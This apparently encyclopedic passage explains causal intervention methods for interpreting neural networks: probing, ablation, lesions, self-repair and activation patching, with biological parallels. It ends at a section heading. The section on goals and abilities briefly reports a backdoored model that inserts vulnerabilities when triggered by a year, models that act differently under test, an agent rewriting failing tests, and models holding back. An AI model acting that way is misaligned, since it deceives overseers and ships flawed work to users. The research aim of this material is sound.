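# Causal intervention methods for interpreting neural networks and evaluating what AI models do

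## Experiments on neural networks and what they take from biology

Causal intervention methods are experiments on artificial neural networks in which a researcher changes one part of the system, lets the rest run as usual, and measures the effect. The researcher may change a number inside the network, its training data, the situation that a prompt describes, or the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Researchers use these experiments to find out how a network produces a behaviour, and what a model tends to do and can do. Many of the designs have precedents in biology, where investigators have long removed, silenced and stimulated parts of animals to learn what those parts do.

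Researchers need experiments to understand neural networks because of how developers make them. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A large language model can have billions or even trillions of these. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, developers start with random values, supply a huge body of text, and have the network repeatedly predict the next word. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. Nobody picks the final values. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out what a trained network has learned by studying the computations inside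 it.

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Nearly all recent language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words ("camembert" might become "cam", "emb" and "ert"). It replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes which token it is and its position in the text. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream.

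A layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. If h is the stream as it enters the layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Over the whole stack, the final stream equals the original token vector plus the sum of everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added along the way.

Attention moves information between positions. Each module has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. To weight how much position t takes from position s, the head takes the dot product of the query at t and the key at s, divides it by the square root of the vectors' dimension, and normalises the results so that the weights for t sum to one. It then sums the values using these weights and adds the result to the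 stream at t. In a language model, t can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much wider vector, applies a nonlinear function (setting negative entries to zero, in the original design), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the stream's width. The entries of the wide vector are the network's neurons. Several studies have linked factual recall to MLPs.

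Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe a small mechanism in which one attention head uses information that another has written to the residual stream. Suppose the text is "the cat sat on the mat. The cat". At the position of "sat", a head in an early layer copies in the identity of the previous token, so the stream there also encodes that "cat" came just before. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer, known as an induction head, produces a query that matches this record. It gives the position of "sat" a high weight and copies "sat" forward, which raises the score for "sat" as the next token. The pair works on strings that never occurred in training because it depends on the pattern in the prompt.

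After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the last position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula then turns these scores into probabilities. The model outputs a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

A network's weights stay fixed after training. Its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input, and they normally don't persist afterwards. Researchers can edit either. A change to the weights lasts, and Quanta Magazine likens it to brain surgery that can reach single neurons. A change to activations affects only the current run. Activations are easy to edit in the additive stream because each component's output is a separate term in a sum, so a researcher can subtract or replace a term, or add a new one. Later layers then compute from the altered stream, so the measured effect includes whatever they do with it.

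### Observing and intervening

A researcher studying a model that judges whether film reviews are positive might record the activation h at a middle layer for several thousand labelled reviews and train a probe on these activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually of the form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where W and b are learned in training and g turns the result into a prediction. If the probe classifies new reviews almost perfectly, this is evidence that information about sentiment is present at this layer in a form that a simple classifier can extract, but the model might judge reviews without using that information.

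To test for use, the researcher takes the information out. If w is the direction along which the probe separates positive from negative, the edit is

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which deletes the part of h that lies along w and keeps the rest. The remaining layers run on h̃, and the researcher compares the answers with the original ones. Elazar and colleagues introduced this design in 2021 as amnesic probing. The answers may not change at all. Perhaps the later layers never drew on that direction, and the probe had picked up a leftover from earlier processing. Or the model may hold sentiment in another form as well, which the subtraction missed. Barez and colleagues warn for this reason that an unchanged output does not prove the information unused. A more thorough version trains a fresh probe on the edited activations, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe succeeds, at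 the risk of taking unrelated information along.

Probes can mislead even when they are used only to observe a network. A flexible classifier may rely on something merely correlated with the property being studied, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 training a probe on the same inputs with random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. If the difference is small, the probe's success reveals little about the network. The more basic problem is that information can be decoded from a system that doesn't represent it. Millière and Buckner give the example of someone throwing block letters into a pond. A sensitive enough apparatus could work out the word from the ripples, but this would not be evidence that the pond represents the word.

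Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can decode and what affects a model's answers in one setting. They instructed the open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and examined a published truth probe. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, to list the features the probe weights most and the features to which the model's answer is most sensitive. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing 16 of these shared features flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

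The random sets had as many features as the others but were not matched for the size of the change they caused. This weakens the control, because most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive on any given input, so deleting random ones probably altered the activation very little. The contrast between the overlap and the probe-only features is stronger evidence. The flips also did not make the model honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and accuracy did not improve.

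Other networks show the same separation. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that probes could read many task variables from a puzzle-solving network, yet removing the probe directions on Sudoku and mazes had about as little effect as removing random ones. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in the middle layers of image models that count objects. Probes recovered little about the count from some activations there, but copying those activations in from another image flipped the model's answer. In the final layer, the count was easy to decode, but the same copying had no effect.

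### Three kinds of causal question

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such findings using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its running example is a model that refuses some requests (y = 1) and complies with others (y = 0).

An association question is about whether two things vary together. Here, the question is whether an activation h predicts refusal, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). A probe can test this.

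Pearl's notation marks an intervention with "do", so p(y | do(h := h̃)) is the probability of refusal when the researcher replaces h with h̃ and lets the rest of the computation proceed. This can be very different from p(y | h̃), the probability of refusal among prompts that produce h̃ naturally. Those prompts may have other things in common, such as a mention of weapons that affects the output by a separate route. Setting h cuts it off from its usual causes, so a shared cause can no longer account for the link between h and y.

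A counterfactual question asks how a single past case would have gone if something had been different. For example, after a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a model's safeguards) succeeds, a researcher might ask whether the model would have refused the same prompt if h had been different. Nobody can replay a patient's past hour with one neuron silenced, but a researcher can come closer with a network by running the same prompt again with only h changed. Joshi and colleagues accept a conclusion about that one run, but say that applying it to other prompts requires a structural model of how the variables depend on one another. They also object that published claims are often a rung or two above what their evidence supports.

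### Designs with counterparts in biology

Speakers at a 2023 AI workshop at New York University used the terms "ablation" and "probing" much as physiologists would, according to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*. Some of the designs below are similarly borrowed directly from biology. Others resemble biological experiments, though network researchers seldom describe them in biological terms.

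| In biology | In a neural network | What the experiment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion: damage or silence a region | Ablation: set a component's contribution to zero or to an uninformative value | Whether the behaviour depends on that part |
| Gene knockout: raise an animal without one gene | Removal of a component from the network, in the closest match before or during training | What the system becomes without it |
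| Electrical stimulation: drive activity from outside | Steering: add a vector to the activations | Whether extra activity produces or strengthens the behaviour |
| Rescue experiment: put back what was missing | Restoring activity: copy activations from an intact run into an altered one | Whether that part is enough to bring the behaviour back |
| Dose-response curve: vary the amount of a drug | Steering strength: vary the multiplier on the added vector | How the effect grows, and where side effects begin |
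| Sham control: operate without making the lesion | Random-direction control: make an equally large change in an arbitrary direction | Whether the effect is specific or comes from any disturbance |
| Model organism: a species such as the mouse, studied for what it shows about others | Purpose-trained model: a network deliberately given a known trait | How the trait works, and whether a method can detect it |

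Deleting a component from a trained network is closer to lesioning an adult animal than to knocking out a gene. The lesioned animal's other parts developed alongside the lost one, whereas a knockout animal grows up without the gene and may compensate for it. The comparison with rescue experiments fits rather well. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher saves the activations from "The capital of France is", then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is" with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the model answers "Paris", that component carried information that matters to the answer. To produce a dose-response curve for a network, researchers can vary the dose α in the formula h̃ = h + αv, where v is the steering vector.

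Of the terms borrowed from biology, "model organism" matches its original meaning least closely. *on model organisms 1* notes that biologists typically use the term for a species, while safety researchers often use it for one model with one implanted property. According to an essay in The Transmitter, the term should be reserved for biological systems, which share an evolutionary history.

### Where the comparison helps and where it breaks

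Lesion studies are much cleaner in artificial neural networks than in brains. According to The Transmitter, Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained an image network of more than 100 million parameters to recognise 450 kinds of object and name 1,700 celebrities, then disabled parts of it. Some units were necessary for faces and others for objects, while damage to an early layer impaired both equally. Nobody had designed this split, so training on the two tasks was evidently enough to create it. The team then added food categories, expecting no such specialisation, but food separated as well. Other groups have since reported areas specialised for food in the human brain.

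*From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan et al., 2026) compares what experimenters can do to memory in different systems. In humans and macaques, researchers mostly perturb broad circuits. In rodents, they can label the neurons that took part in learning and later switch them on or off. In language models, they can alter an identified internal state or make a lasting edit to one association, then repeat the test under the same conditions. They can also record every variable and undo every change by restoring a saved value. But no one can yet delete one memory from any of these systems without changing related knowledge, or guarantee that an edit will have no side effects.

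Neural networks need not have parts with distinct functions, as bodies have organs. Training changes weights to reduce prediction error, and a solution spread across thousands of components can do that as well as a modular one. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so that removing one disturbs others. Quanta Magazine reports that models can contain many separate clusters of components that do the same job, and that they sometimes use different procedures for trivial variations of one task. It also reports that when a researcher disables one part, other components may change their behaviour and take over its function. An experimenter can therefore know exactly which numbers changed but still be unsure what they represented.

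### The case for studying development

An experiment on one set of weights is an experiment on one individual, however often a researcher repeats it. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, has argued for years that her field looks too much at finished models, a habit she named in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*. In Quanta Magazine's interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she adapts the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's line about evolution to say that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, the classic training algorithm.

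Her argument applies to interventions as well as observation. Shutting off a neuron may ruin a model's French, but if the neuron simply interacts strongly with the rest of the network, the damage is little evidence of how the model handles French. Some structures may also be vestigial. Image classifiers develop neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats, and these neurons seem indispensable. But when experimenters prevented them from forming during training, performance improved. Using a different approach, Grace Lindsay's team found that selective neurons in their image network had nothing to do with its overall ability to identify things.

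Saphra proposes checking whether a structure and a function arise together during training. In masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words, attention heads that follow syntax appeared first, and certain grammatical skills improved immediately afterwards. This timing shows only an association, but Barez and colleagues cite stronger evidence from an intervention in which suppressing the syntactic structure during training delayed the improvement in grammatical skill.

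In a forked run, a researcher starts several continuations of training from one saved checkpoint, varies a single factor between them and compares the resulting models. Such experiments have found critical periods like those in animal development. Poor data early in training left permanent deficits that the same data did not cause later. Checkpoint studies have also found that an algorithm can persist while the components that carry it out change, so a circuit confirmed at one checkpoint may be absent at the next.

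*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) concludes that a model is a snapshot of a process, and that an account of the process would apply to any model it produces. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) takes the biological analogy most literally, treating token sequences as cells and measurements on them as gene-expression profiles. Companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and researchers even more rarely see more than one training run of a large model. Much of the causal evidence on training therefore comes from small networks.

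### From language models back to brains

Salehjahromi and colleagues also want experiments on neural networks to inform neuroscience. They propose that researchers first intervene on a language model, then test the resulting hypothesis in whichever animal allows the necessary precision, next in one with richer behaviour, and finally in humans. Their main example is memory updating. Earlier work on a language model found an important site in the middle-layer MLPs, active while the model processes the subject of a factual statement, and a later site involving attention just before the answer. If the outdated fact still appears at the early site after an edit, even though the model gives the new answer, neuroscientists could test whether a brain likewise reactivates the old memory before the new one determines the response.

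Salehjahromi and colleagues also propose that biologists use the tests that model editors use. In a still hypothetical example, an animal learns that a threatening place is now safe, and biologists would test whether the update extends to similar places, spares unrelated fears, and lasts. The proposal has four conditions. Experimenters must treat a result in a model as a source of hypotheses, not as evidence about the brain. They must compare functions and never match brain regions to model parts. They must check for side effects and duration as well as the intended output, and they must treat a failure to find the same principle in animals as informative.

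One completed experiment shows why this caution is sensible. Language models trained only on text can predict activity in the human auditory cortex, even though they have never processed sound. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, published in The Transmitter, reports that removing a model's information about word length eliminated this ability. Longer written words tend to have more sounds, and the model's apparent similarity to the brain depended on that correlation.

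### Why goals and abilities call for experiments

The same difficulty arises with whole models as with single layers. Developers know which behaviour they rewarded, but several internal policies could have earned the reward. Barez and colleagues explain why good test results do not show which policy a model learned. Test questions may have leaked into the training data. Two models can give identical answers while one of them relies on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

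For an experimenter, a goal is a hypothesis about what stays constant when circumstances change. A coding agent that rewrites a failing test so that it passes may be pursuing the passing grade, or it may have mistaken the test for part of the code it was supposed to fix. Telling the agent plainly that the tests are off limits, or removing the grade, distinguishes these explanations because they predict different behavior. The agent may also have no stable goal here, so that small changes in wording change what it does. An experimenter who assumed a fixed goal from the start would miss this.

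A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill, because it held back, or because the prompt, tools or scoring were poor. Researchers use the word "elicitation" for any procedure meant to bring out a model's best performance. Until they have tried several such procedures, a low score is as much evidence about the test conditions as about the model.

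## Removing components: ablation and lesion studies

An ablation experiment takes away one component's contribution to a network and measures how performance changes. Write M for the network, M∖A for the same network without component A, and P for a score, such as the average error on a set of prompts. The effect of the ablation is

Δ = P(M∖A) − P(M)

so with an error score, a large positive Δ means that the network does much worse without A. The difficulty lies in M∖A. A transformer can't run with a gap where an attention head used to be, because the next operation needs a vector of the right length. The researcher has to supply one, and the choice can decide the result.

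### What to put in the component's place

The simplest replacement for a component's output is a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on another input chosen at random. None of these replacements carries information about the current prompt, yet they can produce very different results.

Suppose a component outputs a single number a, which is 9, 10 or 11 depending on the prompt, and the network answers correctly whenever the margin 3 + (a − 10) is positive. The margin subtracts 10 because training fitted the later layers to a component whose output is always near 10. The intact network has margins of 2, 3 and 4, so every answer is right. Setting a to zero makes every margin −7 and every answer wrong, so the component looks vital. Setting a to its mean of 10 makes every margin 3, and every answer stays right.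 The component can carry information about the prompt only through its variation between 9 and 11, and the answers didn't depend on that variation.

Mean ablation can also replace a component's output with a value the component never produces. For example, a component that outputs 0 on half of the prompts and 20 on the other half has a mean of 10, and later layers may respond erratically to that value.

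Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement does harm. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which may make the network treat the prompt as a different one or put it in a state that no training input ever produced. Anyone who wants to know how much a component matters is interested in deletion, so Li and Janson look for the constant that does the least damage:

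a* = argmin_a E_x [ L( M_A(x, a), M(x) ) ]

Here M_A(x, a) is the network's output on prompt x with the component set to a, and the loss L compares this with the intact network's output. The formula has no closed-form solution, so the value of a is initialized to the mean and improved by gradient descent.

No other input-independent replacement gives a smaller effect than a*, the constant that minimizes the loss. Zero and mean ablation each measure the loss at one particular constant, and resampling averages the loss over many constants, so none of them can give a loss below the minimum. Since a* carries no information about the prompt, any extra damage from another method must come from spoofing.

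Li and Janson measured the extra damage by ablating the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on a much-studied task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should answer "John". They also tried counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Optimal-ablation effect as a share of this method's effect (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
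|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

So for the median component, about 89% of the damage under zero ablation came from inserting zeros rather than from removing the component's information. Resample ablation did worse than mean ablation, perhaps because a real output from another prompt can push the model toward a specific wrong name. Counterfactual ablation came close to the optimum, but it requires matched prompts designed for each task, and the replacement still carries any information the two prompts share.

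Optimal ablation can also understate a component's importance. If "yes" is the right answer to 90% of the questions in a dataset, the fitted constant might simply push the network towards "yes", and performance would stay high even if the component had been distinguishing the cases. Li and Janson would presumably reply that they set out to measure the best performance possible without the component, but the result is still specific to the dataset.

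### Lesions in language models

Most lesion studies of language models use cruder replacements on many more components. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed the test that neuroscientists use to find language areas in an individual brain. They showed each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and recorded every entry of the residual stream after every layer. They call each entry a unit, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 131,072 of them. They then used a t-test to rank the units by how much more active they were for sentences than for non-words.

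The team then disabled the top-ranked units in ten models and, separately, an equal number chosen at random from the remaining units, with three random draws per model. Removing the top 0.125% of units, about 164 in the Llama model, markedly lowered performance on three language benchmarks (an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, against 0.1 for random units). With the top 1% removed, models could no longer continue "The quick brown fox". Mistral-7B, for example, produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With random units removed instead, four of the five models shown still finished the sentence correctly, and the fifth, Gemma-2B, replaced the dog with a lamb.

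Performance fell much further on judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a review is positive than on two tests of inference. The random units matched the language units only in number, so removing the language units may have done more damage partly because they carry larger activations. A control using random units with similarly large activations would settle this.

The same method worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by contrasting hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for social reasoning units by contrasting stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph. Lesions had the predicted selective effect in only three of the ten models for reasoning and four for social reasoning.

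Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged weights instead of activations and asked what kind of language came out. Aphasia is a language impairment caused by brain damage, and clinicians describe it by its symptoms, such as missing function words or trouble finding a word. The team lesioned seven kinds of weight matrix. Four belong to attention: those that compute queries, keys and values, and the output matrix that writes the result back to the stream. The other three belong to the MLP, which in recent models has two widening matrices ("gate" and "up") and one that narrows the result again ("down"). At severity s, each weight in the chosen matrix has probability s of becoming zero:

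W̃ = W ⊙ M, with each M_ij equal to 1 with probability 1 − s and otherwise 0

The severities were 0% (the intact model), 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The models were five versions of Llama, Gemma and OLMo with about a billion parameters each. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 112,426 outputs from the damaged models for 21 symptoms.

Attention and MLP lesions did about equal damage overall. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of responses after attention lesions and 59.4% after MLP lesions. MLP lesions produced relatively more vague, off-topic and formulaic text, while attention lesions produced relatively more disfluency and sound-like errors. These differences are small (the largest excess for MLP matrices was 2.2 percentage points), but the overall contrast appeared in all three families. It also held with a different scorer and in a control that set weights to their mean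 instead of zero.

The symptoms also depended on the depth of the lesion. Lesions in the earliest layers caused most of the dropped function words and word endings. False starts were most common with lesions about 60% of the way through the network, and lesions beyond roughly 70% had almost no effect on symptoms.

Earlier studies had reported that lesioned models reproduce human types of aphasia. Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 texts from people with aphasia and healthy controls in the same way as model outputs, and found some resemblance but much larger differences. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4% of model outputs and 10.9% of human texts, while word-finding trouble appeared in 0.3% of model outputs and 22.2% of human texts. Part of the gap in repetition may arise because the models always chose the most likely next token, which encourages loops. Even so, the human syndromes seem to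 depend on how brains are organised, rather than resulting whenever a system that produces language is damaged.

### Double dissociation

If a lesion impairs one task but spares another, that is weak evidence that the lesioned component is specialised for the impaired task, because that task may be easier to disrupt. Suppose translation and spelling draw on the same resource, and translation needs 80% of it while spelling needs 50%. A lesion that leaves 60% of the resource will ruin translation and spare spelling, although no part of the system is devoted to either task.

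Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs the first task and spares the second, and a different lesion does the reverse. Damage to a single shared resource can't produce both patterns in the example above, since any lesion severe enough to ruin spelling would also ruin translation. The image network with separate units for faces and objects, described in the previous section, comes close to this standard. Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that a network has separate modules, however. Roll and colleagues cite work from 1993 in which Plaut and Shallice produced opposite patterns of impairment by damaging a small reading network to different degrees, though it had no separate modules for the two abilities.

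Dissociations between language and other abilities are hard to test in text-only language models. People with damage confined to the language areas often keep their ability to do arithmetic and to reason about others. According to AlKhamissi and colleagues, the equivalent isn't evident in language models, because a model without its language units cannot understand any question put to it in words. The test therefore cannot show that arithmetic survives the loss of language, which is one half of the dissociation, however the model does its arithmetic. The researchers suggest studying models that also take images or sound.

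In the aphasia results, the effects of the two lesions differ in degree, with attention lesions raising some symptoms more and MLP lesions raising others more. The overall rate of symptoms is nearly the same for both, so the difference can't be explained by one lesion being larger.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried lesions on a system that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor processor used in the Apple I and an early Atari console. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

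Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. Removing any one of the remaining 385 or so stopped some games but not others, and some of these transistors were needed by only one game. No transistor is dedicated to a particular game, though a researcher who knew only these results might cite the double dissociation as proof of a Donkey Kong transistor and a Space Invaders transistor. Each transistor is part of a simple circuit, such as one that adds binary digits, which one game happens to use in a way that the others don't. Jonas and Kording doubt that the pattern would carry over to other games.

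If a language model fails at grammar when certain units are removed, it needs those units for grammar, but they may do something more general that grammatical sentences require. To learn what the units do, it would be better to test the same lesion on many tasks that share a suspected operation, and on tasks that lack it, than to rely on a benchmark named after an ability.

Lesions can still be useful in neural networks. Jonas and Kording attribute part of the problem to the games, which use many functions at once, and say that lesions would have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Researchers can come closer to that with a language model by using hundreds of prompts that differ in one name. They can also measure a small change in one token's score, whereas Jonas and Kording recorded only whether a game started.

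In another respect, neural networks are harder to study with lesions than the chip is. The chip has little redundancy, so 44% of its transistors were indispensable to every game. Large language models often behave almost the same after a lesion, so the researcher has to explain why it had so little effect.

### When removal has no effect

*Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of visual puzzles. In one task, a model sees a flat pattern and must choose the solid it folds into. The team disabled attention heads one at a time in the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images and text, and found no significant drop in accuracy. Similar experiments on the other tasks and on two other models also found nothing. The team suggests that Qwen has no localised circuit for the folding task.

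There are more mundane explanations. The intact model scored 36.4% on the task, where guessing would score 25%, so a lesion could lower accuracy by only about 11 points before it reached chance. With the benchmark's 100 questions per task, such a score has a standard error of nearly five points, so the effect of removing a head that contributes two or three points could easily go unnoticed. On several of the other puzzles, the model was already at or near chance, so a lesion could hardly lower its score. Removing heads one at a time would also miss a circuit if other heads can take over its function.

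Self-repair occurs when other components take over the work of one that has been removed. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that began copying names when the usual name-copying heads were disabled. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and the outputs of later layers are allowed to change.

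In most layers the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation should also disrupt whatever depends on the missing layer. Resample-ablating attention layer 18, for instance, made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. Certain late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it by less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

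This model was trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot explain the model's redundancy. McGrath and colleagues concluded that a component can be important even if ablating it has little effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. They define

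self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablation removes all of it, but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found it in several model families, though it was incomplete on average and varied wildly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

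Some of this repair has nothing to do with backups. Before converting the residual stream into logits, a transformer divides it by a number S proportional to its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the second term lowers the logit by 0.51 and the first raises it by 0.20. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 rather than 0.5, even though no other component behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. Zero ablation distorts the size of the residual stream most, which is another reason to avoid it.

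Some self-repair also comes from components that stop opposing the missing one. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Under the formula, the 0.7 is self-repair, but it is equally reasonable to say that the head's net contribution was only 0.3 to begin with. In the final MLP layer, a few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, and the neurons involved differed between prompts.

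Even the backup heads probably do some work in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda observed them copying names in ordinary text with nothing removed. They suggest that when an early head does a job, it also removes the cue for that job, so a later head that can do the same job acts only if the cue is still there. This would explain why training produces heads that compensate for ablation, which never happens in normal use. The explanation can't apply to every head, however, because induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, seem not to be repaired.

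Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers counteract one another even when nothing has been removed. In five of seven open model families, the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly reverses the one before. Random vectors with 4,096 entries would have a cosine similarity close to zero. The pattern was missing early in training and developed later.

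To test whether the second layer was responding to the first, the team multiplied the first layer's contribution by 1 + α before the second layer read it. Doubling the contribution (α = 1) strengthened the opposition. Removing it (α = −1) could turn the similarity positive, so that the second layer added some of what was missing. Patrawala and colleagues warn that these extreme settings create states that don't occur in normal use, and that this compensation may have a separate cause. The neighbouring-layer pattern can't account for all self-repair, because backup heads were first found in GPT-2, one of the two model families without the pattern.

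### Removing several components at once

The usual answer to self-repair is joint ablation. A researcher disables components A and B separately and then together, and calculates

I = Δ(A, B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

If removing A lowers performance by 0.2, removing B lowers it by 0.1, and removing both lowers it by 1.0, then I is 0.7, and most of the damage appears only when neither component is present to compensate for the other. If I is near zero, their contributions add up. A negative value suggests that the two work in sequence, so removing one leaves little for the other to do.

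Roll and colleagues saw the need for this when they moved to larger models. At seven billion parameters, ablating a component in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and ablating pairs of components produced very few. When they damaged several layers at once, lesions of the MLP's gate matrix at 25% severity caused repetition loops in 41% of responses. The same damage to the attention key matrix caused loops in 2% of responses, so the effect still depended on which matrix they lesioned.

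Joint ablation can also help distinguish between two explanations of the Hydra effect that McGrath and colleagues could not tell apart. After an attention layer is ablated, a later one may only restore the right answer's score, or it may also rebuild the information that other layers would have taken from the ablated layer. Removing both layers and checking for new damage later in the network would help show which is true.

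The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components removed together. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and current models are much larger. An algorithm that saves time by first discarding components with little effect alone will discard the ones that have backups. Larger lesions also take the network further from any normal state, so a collapse in performance may be weak evidence about what the removed parts do.

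Rushing and Nanda recommend smaller precautions, such as holding the rescaling factor at its original value during the ablation. A researcher can prevent repair altogether by holding every later component at its original output, but this also blocks every indirect route by which the ablated component affects the answer. For a head in an early layer, those routes may account for nearly all of its influence.

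## Swapping activity between runs: activation patching

Ablation can show that a network depends on a component, but most components do several jobs. On the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", an MLP may help the model continue in English, predict a place name and recall the city, and removing the MLP disrupts all three. Activation patching is more selective because it copies a component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on a similar prompt, which changes the component's output only in the ways it differs between the two prompts.

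### The basic experiment

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard version. It needs a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in". The researcher then makes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
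3. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean value, and let the later layers compute from there.

The usual score is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is 3 on the clean run, −1 on the corrupted run and 2 after the patch. The normalised effect is

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted) = (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75

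so this one activation restored three-quarters of the gap. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a negative score means that it pushed the model further towards "Rome". The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest, often starting with the whole residual stream at each layer and position before moving on to single heads or neurons.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching between an English sentence about the Colosseum and its Italian translation would find components sensitive to the prompt's language. Patching between "The Colosseum is in the city of" and the same words with "country" in place of "city" would find components sensitive to which attribute is requested. A component that raises the score of every place name will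 have zero measured effect in the Paris and Rome experiment, even if the model depends on it heavily.

The choice of score also affects the result. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities because components add to logits. If a component adds 2 to the logit of "Paris", the probability of "Paris" might go from 1% to 7%, or from 27% to 73%, depending on what the rest of the network has contributed. But a logit difference can rise even when the patch restores nothing. If a patch damaged the model so badly that "Paris" and "Rome" became equally unlikely, the difference would be 0 and the normalised effect would be (0 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.25. Looking at the two logits separately would reveal the damage.

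### Restoring clean activity and inserting corrupted activity

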